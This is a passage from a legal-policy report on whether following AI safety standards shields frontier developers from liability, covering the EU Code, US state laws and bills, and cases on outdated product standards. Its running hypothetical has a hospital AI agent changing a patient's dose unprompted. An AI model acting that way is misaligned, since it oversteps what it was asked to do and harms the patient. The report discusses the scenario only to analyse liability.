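The developer would have to report the incident to the AI Office, and under the Code should do so within 15 days. The AI Office could ask for the developer's evaluation records and run the September test itself. The developer's evaluations may have been state of the art in March 2027, but the Code also requires a signatory to update its risk assessment when it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Much would depend on whether the September test gave the developer such a reason. The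 AI Office might also decide that one wrong dose, however serious for the patient, does not amount to a systemic risk.

If the Commission found that the developer had intentionally or negligently breached Article 55, it could fine the developer, but none of the money would go to the patient. Assuming a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission would take the developer's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

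In a civil court, the patient could argue that an agent that changes a dose without being asked has obviously malfunctioned. If the judge agreed, the developer would have to rebut a presumption that the agent was defective, and having signed the Code would do little to help it. The compliance defence would fail because no law required the agent to change the dose. The development risk defence would probably fail too, since the September test was public and the developer could still update the agent. The patient could also ask the court to order disclosure of the developer's evaluation records, and any corrective measure from the AI Office could be used as evidence of the defect.

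Suppose that the Commission had cited a harmonised standard for testing frontier models in January 2027, and that the developer had followed it, but the standard did not include the September test. The developer would be in a much stronger position with the AI Office. The Commission would have to overcome the presumption that the developer had met its duty, and would find it difficult to call the company negligent for using tests that the Commission itself had accepted. It could still ask the developer to fix the agent, but a large fine would be unlikely. Following the standard would make little difference to the patient's claim.

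## Which US laws and bills turn conformity into legal protection?

Following an AI standard does not appear to protect a frontier developer from damages under any US law now in force. Texas comes closest, but the defence in its AI act works only against penalties that the state's attorney general seeks. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to disclose how they use standards, but don't seem to protect those that follow them. Several state bills, however, would shield developers that follow "industry best practices" from product liability claims.

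The idea behind those bills predates AI. Some states have long given manufacturers an advantage in court for obeying government safety rules, though the value of that advantage has varied widely.

### Older laws that protect compliant products

Under a 2003 Texas law, a manufacturer is presumed not liable if its product's design complied with mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk behind the injury. The injured person can rebut this presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgement of them.

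*Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis*, decided by the Texas Court of Appeals in 2021, shows how a claimant can do this. An SUV going more than 45 miles an hour hit the Reavis family's stopped 2002 Lexus from behind. The front seats bent backwards, and the parents slid up them and hit heads with their two small children, fracturing the children's skulls. The seats met the federal strength standard, but the family's expert showed the jury videos of a lawn chair and a banquet chair passing the same test. The standard had not changed significantly since 1967. Every car manufacturer greatly exceeded it, Toyota by more than 600 percent, and Toyota's own expert agreed that the standard alone had proven inadequate.

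The family also argued that Toyota had misled two US senators who asked about the standard in 2016, and the appeals court held that the jury could reasonably have agreed. One internal document listed delays to federal safety regulations as a "win" for the company's safety and regulatory group. A presumption of this kind gives manufacturers an extra reason to want such delays, because the old standard protects them as long as it stays in place.

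The appeals court upheld a judgment of about $194 million against Toyota, but the case is a weak precedent because the two sides settled (Buehler, 2022, *Toyota, Family Settle $194M Lexus Seat Defect Claims*) and the Supreme Court of Texas vacated the judgments without considering the merits (*Orders Pronounced January 7, 2022*, 2022).

Two years later the same court, the Supreme Court of Texas, made the presumption much harder to rebut in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*. The case concerned a minivan whose rear middle seat belt could detach from its lower anchor. Milburn fastened the belt while it was detached, which left her lap unbelted, and a crash paralysed her. When her lawyers asked 53 people to fasten a detached belt, 50 did it incorrectly. The jury found for her, and the trial court awarded her just under $26 million.

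In June 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas reversed that judgment. The federal standard expressly allowed the detachable belt, and the regulator had considered the risk that people would misuse it. The court held that to rebut the presumption, a claimant has to show that the standard itself was inadequate, for example because the regulator overlooked a risk or looked only at cost. Proving that the design was dangerous isn't enough. If she argues that the regulator considered everything but reached the wrong decision, she will usually need a witness who knows how it makes such decisions. Justice Devine objected in a dissent, reproduced on FindLaw, that these requirements would be impossible to satisfy and in effect made the presumption conclusive.

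The majority left room for arguments about standards lag. New technology, or a growing body of research on a risk, could show that a standard was no longer adequate by the time the manufacturer made the product. Milburn offered no such evidence, but the evidence in *Reavis* that a lawn chair can pass a test from the 1960s looks like it could qualify.

A frontier developer can't use the Texas presumption today, because ISO/IEC 42001 is neither federal nor mandatory. Even a mandatory federal version might not help. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), the Texas court refused to apply the presumption to an airbag that failed to deploy, because the federal standard measured how well airbags protect people once they deploy, not how reliably they deploy. A standard about management processes would probably also fail to cover the risk in the earlier example, where a hospital agent changed a patient's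 dose unprompted.

Utah's presumption is more generous about dates but weaker in effect. The *Utah Product Liability Act* refers to the government standards that existed when the manufacturer adopted the design, so a company could benefit from an old standard for as long as it kept an old design. But the Utah Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Nissan North America, Inc* (2007) that claimants can overcome the presumption by proving that a defect is more likely than not, which they have to prove anyway. The court thought the presumption still helped manufacturers by drawing the jury's attention to the importance of compliance. In *Milburn*, the Texas court rejected Utah's approach for the Texas statute because it would make the protection illusory.

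The Supreme Court of Texas lists ten other states with similar presumptions. In Kansas, a claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. This is close to the ordinary negligence test, so a lagging standard should do less damage in Kansas than in Texas.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan went furthest in turning conformity into legal protection. Until 1995, a drug manufacturer there could show the jury that it had complied with government standards, and the jury decided how much that mattered. The legislature then made approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a complete defence, unless the company had deceived the agency or bribed an official.

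In *Taylor v SmithKline Beecham Corporation* (2003), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a legislature may attach legal consequences to findings that an outside body makes for its own purposes, much as it does when it refers to official weights or the time of day. The plaintiffs, who said that diet drugs had injured them, argued that the legislature had unlawfully handed its power to a federal agency. A lower court agreed, reasoning that a statute may rely on outside standards only if they are essentially unchanging, but the Supreme Court rejected that limit.

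The ruling suggests that an AI statute can refer to the latest version of a framework and let an outside body update it. But courts elsewhere may be stricter, and the reasoning depends on the outside body having its own purposes. If a committee of AI companies wrote a standard mainly to obtain immunity under a particular statute, opponents would have a stronger argument that the legislature had let private parties make law.

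Michigan abolished the immunity effective 13 February 2024. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024) sets out the arguments for and against repeal. Men in other states shared in a large settlement over Risperdal, an antipsychotic that had caused some of them to grow breasts, while courts dismissed Michigan residents' claims. The immunity also defeated the attorney general's attempt to recover $20 million from the maker of the painkiller Vioxx. Supporters of the repeal also argued that lawsuits alert the FDA to side effects it did not know about when it approved a drug.

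Defenders replied that FDA approval is rigorous because it requires animal tests, human trials and continued monitoring. They suggested replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Supporters of full repeal thought the exception for deceiving the FDA was inadequate because intentional misrepresentation is hard to prove.

### What the AI laws and bills offer

The newer AI measures differ from these product laws in what a company must follow and whose claims it can then resist.

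| Measure and status | What the company must follow | Protection | Against whom | Who updates the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act (in force) | Latest NIST profile for generative AI or another recognised framework, plus an internal review that finds the violation | Defence to civil penalties | Attorney general | NIST or the other framework's publisher |
| Colorado's original act (replaced before it took effect) | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework | Affirmative defence | Attorney general | The framework's publisher |
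| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws (enacted) | No particular standard, but the developer must disclose how it uses standards | None apparent | – | The developer decides which standards to use |
| Illinois SB 3502, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 (bills) | "Industry best practices" for testing, plus a data sheet for the attorney general | Safe harbour | People bringing product liability claims | Nobody in particular |

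### Texas: a defence against the state

Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as adversarial testing or user feedback. One of these is an internal review, which counts only if the company substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework. Following NIST's framework is therefore not enough by itself, although Fryc describes the act as giving a defence to companies that do so.

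The defence also adds little to the act's other protections. The act already presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and can't sue if the company fixes the problem and documents the fix in that time. Following a framework matters most for violations that a company can't cure, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each, small sums for a frontier developer.

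The act's main prohibitions cover intentional conduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or crime. The hospital agent's developer had no such intent, so it probably wouldn't need this defence. The patient can't sue under the act but could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. The defence wouldn't apply to that claim, because it covers only actions the attorney general brings under the act.

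The words "most recent version" deal with part of the lag problem. When NIST publishes a new profile, companies have to follow it without another vote by the Texas legislature. But if NIST is slow, the old profile still counts. The act also doesn't clearly require the latest edition of any alternative framework, and it doesn't name anyone to decide which frameworks are "recognised".

### Colorado: from risk management to disclosure

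Colorado's original act, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies using such systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show that care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. According to Fryc, the act also offered developers, companies using the systems and others an affirmative defence against the attorney general if they complied with a recognised framework.

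Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. The governor signed the new law in May 2026, and it starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the required risk management programme and the affirmative defences. It instead requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and, in some cases, give them a human review.

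Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defences matters less than it seems because the new duties are clearer. A company can check whether it sent a notice without consulting NIST's recommendations. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements. Both arguments are plausible, since the new law gives companies less reason to rely on an old framework for legal protection but also less reason to adopt one at all.

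It does protect developers in two other ways, whether or not they follow a standard. They are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to by contract, and courts must divide fault between the developer and the company using the system.

### California, New York and Illinois: disclosure without protection

These three states have laws specifically for frontier developers, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois passed the most recent in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires independent audits.

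Fryc notes that California requires a developer to disclose whether and how far it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", while New York requires it to explain how it handles them. A developer could apparently meet the California duty by truthfully reporting that it relies on very few standards.

None of the three laws seems to protect a developer from damages. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their statutes, while California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general but has no equally explicit bar. Such a bar stops an injured person from suing over a breach of the statute, but it doesn't by itself prevent an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product.

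The disclosures could even make those claims easier to bring, because an injured person could cite rivals' published safeguards or the developer's own broken promises as evidence.

Illinois tests more strictly whether developers do what they say. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they are made in good faith. A developer might show a jury a favourable audit, but an audit of compliance with disclosure rules would be weak evidence that a particular agent was safe.

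Supporters of this approach see the lack of a fixed standard as an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that under California's law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can then check their claims. It also calls for the state to strengthen the system for evaluating models. Otherwise, a developer that chose weak methods might satisfy the law by describing them accurately.

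### Bills that would block claims for damages

Illinois SB 3502, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792 would give developers a safe harbour from product liability lawsuits. All three bills were still pending when Fryc surveyed them in 2026. To qualify, a developer would have to test, evaluate and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices". It would also have to give the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-team results. Companies that only use AI would face lighter conditions.

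The phrase "industry best practices" could mean what most developers do or what the most careful ones do. In the hospital case, the developer would point to the majority that had no second model checking the agent's actions, and the patient would point to the two rivals that did. The court would then have to decide nearly the same question as in a negligence case, which would defeat much of the purpose of a safe harbour. If the court chose the majority's practice, the bill would protect developers that were less careful than some of their rivals.

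Other bills are clearer about who chooses the standard. Washington's HB 2157 names NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and would presume that a company following either complies with the bill's requirements. New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate alternatives to NIST's framework. An official with that power could respond to new research faster than a committee, but could also leave a weak standard on the list.

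Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois enacted a different frontier law, SB 315, in July. SB 3444 avoids the problem of an outdated standard only because developers wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to qualify.

In Congress, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would take a similar approach to AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. It would give developers immunity from some claims if they published documents describing how their models work and where they fail, unless they acted recklessly. The patient's case might then depend on whether a doctor was using the agent or the agent was acting alone. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and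 Josh Hawley introduced that September, would instead treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones.

Supporters of safe harbours want companies to know in advance what will protect them. The Texas legislature created its presumption after finding that manufacturers were losing lawsuits over products that met every federal standard. Supporters of Michigan's law argued in 1995 that liability reduced investment in research, discouraged safer drugs and raised insurance premiums. Legal protection can also encourage companies to adopt a framework. In the earlier invented example, a developer had a 60 percent chance of losing a $20 million claim, and certification cut its expected damages by $2 million. Full immunity would eliminate all $12 million of expected damages, so many more developers would get certified.

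That advantage is also the critics' main objection, because a company with full immunity can't reduce its damages any further by exceeding the framework's requirements. Michigan's experience is another reason for caution. The state decided that it had relied too heavily on a federal agency's review when granting immunity, even though that review covered animal tests and human trials. Under the Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills, the developer would do much of the testing itself and send the attorney general a summary.

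### Federal proposals in late 2026

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. *Transformer*, a publication that covers AI policy, described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They treat standards and liability differently:

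- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act could matter most to the hospital patient, who had no contract with the developer. If developers can be liable under the Act without being careless, following a standard would be of little use as a defence. A House Democrat has also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

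Other versions would have restricted the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports on a bipartisan draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the FRONTIER Act, as it stood in October, would still have displaced the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

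Hashim writes mainly about a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that leaked that month. The bill would also displace the three state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Independent evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors under such a system to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's language on state law was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

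Federal preemption of state frontier AI laws would not necessarily bar claims for damages. Negligence claims rest on general law rather than on a statute about AI development, but a court might read a broadly worded ban as covering them too.

A federal law could also change liability without mentioning it. If a regulator adopted mandatory safety standards for AI, a developer that met them could try to invoke the older presumptions in Texas, Utah and other states. The developer would still have to persuade the court that its model was a product and, in Texas, that the standards governed the risk that caused the harm. If it succeeded, an injured Texan would have to prove that the federal standards were inadequate. The revised FRONTIER Act would not have this effect as long as it sets no binding standards.

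## What happened in other industries when standards lagged behind safer practice?

Courts have treated outdated standards very differently. American judges refused to treat compliance with a weak flammability test as a complete defence, and one jury punished a company for relying on it. A table-saw maker lost a lawsuit for not adopting a safety brake, but federal regulators later dropped a proposed rule requiring one. British employers who followed a 1972 noise code were protected from liability until the late 1980s, although the code included a warning that some workers could still lose hearing.

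### Nightwear that passed the test

On 8 December 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc climbed on a chair to turn off a timer above her family's electric stove. Her pyjama top touched a hot burner and caught fire at once. Her mother smothered the flames within about 12 seconds, but Lee Ann had severe burns over a fifth of her body.

The pyjamas were made of Riegel Textile Corporation's flannelette, a soft brushed cotton. The fabric was legal to sell because it had passed CS 191-53, a test that Congress wrote into the Flammable Fabrics Act of 1953. A laboratory held a flame to a small strip of fabric for one second. Brushed fabric passed if it did not ignite, or if the fire took more than four seconds to travel five inches. Riegel's flannelette took 9.8 seconds on average, and only after the testers forced it to ignite.

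Newspaper also passed the flammability test, with a 48 percent margin of safety. An expert for the family burned a copy of the pyjamas on a child-sized mannequin, and the fire went from hem to neck in 4 to 5 seconds. A copy made of newsprint burned only slightly faster. The lawn chair that passed the car-seat test in *Reavis* similarly showed how little a test could require.

In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of Minnesota said that the textile industry had originally written the flammability test, and that Congress had mainly wanted to keep certain highly flammable synthetics off the market. The test was therefore a poor fit for brushed cotton from the start. It was 14 years old when Riegel made the fabric in 1967, but a new edition of the same test would have been no better.

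Flame-retardant chemicals that stayed in cotton through 50 washes had existed since the early 1950s, and English law had required similar nightwear to be treated since that decade. The experts disagreed about whether treated flannelette would sell. The family's experts said mills could have offered it by some point between 1962 and 1966, while Riegel's said the chemicals made the fabric weaker, stiffer and more expensive. In 1967, no American mill was selling treated flannelette in any volume.

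The most damaging evidence against Riegel came from its own papers. In 1956 a senior official had written that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg" with its flannelette. The head of research knew that newspaper passed the test. In April 1968 another official wrote that trial runs of treated flannelette had been satisfactory but that, because of the cost, Riegel would not use the chemicals until federal law required them. That letter came after Riegel had made the fabric but more than a year before the accident.

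The jury awarded $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, and the court upheld both. Riegel argued that a company obeying federal law could not have the guilty state of mind required for punitive damages. The court held that compliance was relevant but not decisive, since Riegel knew that the test did not measure the danger. It also ruled that the federal act did not preempt the award.

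The court in *Gryc* cited earlier cases, two of them from 1967, in which judges had refused to let the test block ordinary compensation. But litigation had done little to change Riegel's behaviour. The company faced only about six lawsuits over its flannelette between 1960 and 1967, although the family presented evidence that fires involving highly flammable clothing killed or seriously injured thousands of people a year. From 1967 to 1969 Riegel spent $140,000 on flame-retardant research, about 8 percent of its research budget.

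By 1980 Riegel had stopped making cotton flannelette, and federal standards for children's sleepwear had become stricter. Riegel cited both changes before the final ruling to argue that punishment would deter nothing, so the ruling can't have caused either. Many manufacturers met the new standards by using a flame retardant called Tris, but in 1977 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) moved to ban it from children's clothing because of a cancer risk.

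### Table saws without a brake

In 1999 Stephen Gass invented SawStop, a brake for table saws. It detects when the blade touches flesh, stops the blade and pulls it down into the saw, so the user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger. He showed it to Ryobi and other large manufacturers in 2000. None of them adopted it, and in 2004 his company began selling its own saws.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private safety organisation, first published the relevant consensus standard, UL 987, in 1971. A technical panel at UL handles the standard's requirements for table saws. Revisions in 2005 and 2007 significantly changed the blade guards, but neither required a brake.

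In April 2005, Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor when his left hand slipped into the blade of a $179 Ryobi saw. He sued Ryobi. Stephen Gass, who had invented a brake that stops a saw blade when it touches skin, testified for Osorio that the brake would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Ryobi answered that it would also make a small saw heavier, and that wet wood could trigger it by mistake. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million.

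In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011), the First Circuit upheld the verdict. Under Massachusetts law, the jury could compare the safer design's extra cost and weight with the danger, and that design did not already have to be in use. The opinion never mentions UL 987, so it is not a ruling on compliance with that standard. But a footnote quotes an earlier Massachusetts case that lets lawyers argue that industry standards should be stricter.

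Judge Hand's formula from *Carroll Towing* gives a rough idea of whether the brake was worth the money. According to the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), hospital emergency departments treated about 34.7 blade injuries for every 10,000 saws in use in 2010. If a saw lasts ten years, which is an assumption, that makes about 0.035 injuries per saw. A $150 brake that prevented nearly all of the harm would pay for itself if the average injury cost more than:

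$150 ÷ 0.035 ≈ $4,300

In 2017 about one in ten of these injuries was an amputation, so the average cost was probably higher than that. In a much fuller analysis, the CPSC estimated that requiring a brake on all new saws would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

### Why the brake did not spread

SawStop blamed its competitors and sued a group of them in 2014. According to the allegations described in the Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the manufacturers decided at an industry meeting in October 2001 that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would, and chose none. By this account, injured people could use one company's sale of saws with the brake as evidence against the others, but as long as no company sold them, all could keep telling juries that the brake was not viable. SawStop also claimed that the manufacturers controlled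 the UL panel that rejected its proposal to require a brake.

No court found any of these allegations to be true. The judges dismissed the claims about the UL panel because SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy to manipulate the standard. They let the boycott claim continue, but SawStop lost a later appeal in the Fourth Circuit. The companies also had ordinary reasons to hesitate, since SawStop wanted royalties of about 8 percent of wholesale prices for a device that nobody had yet tested on the market.

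Still, a manufacturer could have the alleged motive without any conspiracy. If it knows that courts treat a rival's safer design as evidence against it, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, it has its own reason to hope that no rival adopts one first. The rule that lets courts demand more than a lagging standard requires may therefore discourage companies from being the first to improve on that standard.

The panel also improved the standard by requiring a new kind of guard, built from separate pieces around the blade. The requirement took effect in UL 987 in January 2010, and the trade association estimated that 80 percent of the small bench saws sold in 2017 had one of these guards. But emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, and the CPSC found no statistically significant trend. Users removed the new guards, as they had the old ones, to see the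 blade better or to make certain cuts. The comparison isn't perfect, because old saws remain in use for years and the CPSC did not account for changes in how people used them. Still, it suggests that a committee can revise a standard, and companies can follow it, without much effect on the injuries it is meant to prevent.

UL held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on requiring brakes. Both proposals failed, despite support from CPSC staff. In 2017 UL instead published a test method for brakes as a recommendation, and said that adding brakes would further reduce injuries.

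The federal rulemaking took even longer. Gass and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC in April 2003. The agency began work on a rule in October 2011, six days after the *Osorio* ruling, published a proposal in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Under the revised proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that people had expected the rule to take effect soon. Instead, the CPSC formally withdrew it on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition (Federal Register, 2025).

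CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* objects to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition. The concern about competition had some basis. In 2017 a US trade agency barred Bosch from importing saws with a rival brake because they infringed two SawStop patents. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up one patent if the CPSC made the technology mandatory. *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024) pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had just sued Felder, another company with a competing system. Felder's system was no substitute on a building site because it came only on industrial saws costing $15,000 or more, according to ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule*.

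### Factory noise under a 1972 code

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, at 15. For the next 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, which slightly damaged her hearing. The recommended limit in the official Code of Practice was 90 decibels.

The decibel scale is logarithmic. Every 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so a 90-decibel sound carries about three times as much energy as an 85-decibel one.

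A subcommittee of the government's Industrial Health Advisory Committee prepared the code on workplace noise, and the Department of Employment published it in 1972, so it was official guidance rather than a consensus standard. It drew on new research into hearing loss among industrial workers, and it warned that its limits were not guaranteed to remove all risk, because people vary in how easily noise harms them. The safer alternative was simply to offer ear protectors, which had existed since the early twentieth century, to people who worked in 85 to 90 decibels.

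Better information soon became available in an international standard in 1975 and a British one in 1976, which gave methods for predicting how much hearing loss a given level of noise would cause. But neither set a limit. The international standard left that to the authorities, and the British one referred readers back to the 1972 code. An employer could therefore have read the latest consensus standard and been directed to the 1972 limit.

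In 2007, the trial judge held that employers with average knowledge could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when the terms of a 1986 European directive became widely known. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2009. It held that the Factories Act required workplaces to be safe whatever level of risk people accepted at the time, and that Mrs Baker's employer should have acted by January 1978. It awarded her two-thirds of £5,000.

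In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court overturned that award by three to two and restored the trial judge's decision, according to the summary published with the judgment (UK Supreme Court, 2011). Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* explains that the majority regarded the code as clear official guidance that set an appropriate standard.

The trial judge had treated two of the employers differently. Both belonged to large groups with central health and safety advice, and he found that their managers understood the risk from noise below 90 decibels by early 1983. He allowed them two years to act and would have held them liable from the start of 1985. He relied on a 1968 judgment, under which an employer with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take more than the standard precautions. He conceded that it was unattractive for companies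 that took noise seriously to end up worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance".

That part of the case is weaker authority than it first appears. None of the people suing those two companies proved that their work there had damaged their hearing, so the 1985 date did not make the companies liable in these claims. In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance accepted the 1968 principle but thought the trial judge had not applied it as its author meant it. If the principle applies to AI, it will usually count against frontier developers because they know so much about new risks.

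Reliance on the code ended through new legislation rather than a court ruling. From 1 January 1990, British regulations implementing the European directive required employers to make ear protectors available where noise exceeded 85 decibels. Regulations in 2005 required employers to provide protectors at 85 decibels and, on request, at 80.

### What researchers have measured

Appeal courts tend to hear unusual disputes, so three cases can't show how companies normally respond to the law. Medicine provides better evidence, because US law has traditionally judged doctors by their profession's usual practice.

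Many states once compared a doctor with others in the same area in malpractice cases, and later switched to a national comparison. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, Michael Frakes (2013) used hospital discharge records to compare states that switched with states that did not. After a switch, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30 to 50 percent. If doctors in one state deliver 30 percent of babies by caesarean section and the national rate is 20 percent, a 40 percent reduction in the gap would bring the state down to 26 percent.

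Frakes found no sign that patients' health changed. Doctors seem to have moved towards the practice the law compared them with, whether or not it was better than their own. Doctors in a state with unusually good practice would have moved towards the average too. This is the strongest evidence here that a legal standard can change professional practice, but it comes from a field where custom largely decided cases. A standard that courts treat only as evidence should have a smaller effect.

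In a second study, *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and judged how each would have ended under a safe harbour, a law protecting doctors who followed clinical guidelines. The outcome would have changed in the doctor's favour in about 1 percent of the claims, or roughly three. A safe harbour changes the result only when a guideline covers the treatment and the doctor followed it but would otherwise have lost. That combination seems to be rare.

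If legal protection persuaded more doctors to follow good guidelines, fewer patients might get hurt. The simulation could not measure this benefit directly because it took the doctors' past conduct as given, so it may understate the effect of a real law. It also depended on reviewers' judgement about how old claims would have ended.

Ohio has had a safe harbour for cybersecurity since November 2018. A company that suffers a data breach has a defence to tort claims that it lacked reasonable security if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 series. When the publisher revises a framework, the company has one year to conform to the new version. An old framework still counts until its publisher revises it, as under the Texas AI act.

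There seems to be no good study of whether Ohio's law reduced breaches or raised spending on security. Such a study would be hard to do because most large companies operate in many states and don't publish their security budgets, and several other states have since passed similar laws. Ohio's law is therefore a useful example of how to draft a safe harbour, but legislatures can't yet use it to judge whether one works.

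Another worry is that liability discourages companies from developing anything new. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, higher costs were associated with more product research. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. At very high levels, the effect turned negative. The companies and industries may also have differed in other ways that affected research spending, but the pattern is plausible. A company can reduce a moderate risk by designing a safer product, but it may leave the market if the risk is ruinous.

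Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found evidence in medical technology that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that medical device patents fell after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, perhaps because buyers who faced fewer lawsuits had less use for devices that made treatment safer. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examined medical implants in the 1990s, when lawsuits over failed implants led large chemical companies to stop supplying the materials. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third compared with other devices.

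The chemical companies earned very little from implants and could face enormous claims over them, so they had good reason to stop selling. A frontier developer is in a different position because the model is its main business. A cloud provider or data supplier that earns little from AI safety work might behave more like the chemical companies. Both studies count patents, which are weak evidence of whether the inventions prevented injuries.

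### How long old practice survived

The table compares the three histories. Its dates for safer methods are rough, because people disputed when each one became practical.

| Industry | Old standard | Safer method | First court ruling for an injured person | General change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's nightwear | 1953 | Feasible by 1962–66, on the family's evidence | 1967 at the latest | Stricter federal standards by 1980 |
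| Table saws | 1971, with later editions | Shown to manufacturers in 2000, on sale from 2004 | *Osorio*, upheld in 2011 | None; the CPSC withdrew its rule in 2025 |
| Factory noise | 1972 | Ear protectors, with methods for predicting the risk from 1976 | None against average employers | New regulations in 1990 |

Only the noise case shows a lagging standard holding back safer practice through liability law. Employers who followed the code had a defence to claims like Mrs Baker's for most of two decades, so they had little to gain in court by doing more. For about 13 of those years, they could have estimated the harm by asking an expert.

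In the two American industries, the standards gave companies only limited protection from liability. Within 14 years of the flammability test's adoption, courts no longer treated passing it as sufficient, and the *Osorio* verdict came about a decade after Ryobi first saw the brake. Practice still changed slowly. Treated fabric and braked saws cost more, the brake was patented, and relatively few injured people seem to have sued. The old standards may have added to the delay by letting companies tell regulators and customers that their products had passed, but the available evidence doesn't separate that effect from the others.

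Regulation was not reliably faster. Congress wrote the weak flammability test into law, and the CPSC worked on a saw rule for 22 years without issuing one. The noise limit changed when it did largely because a European directive set a deadline of 1 January 1990.

### What does not carry over to AI

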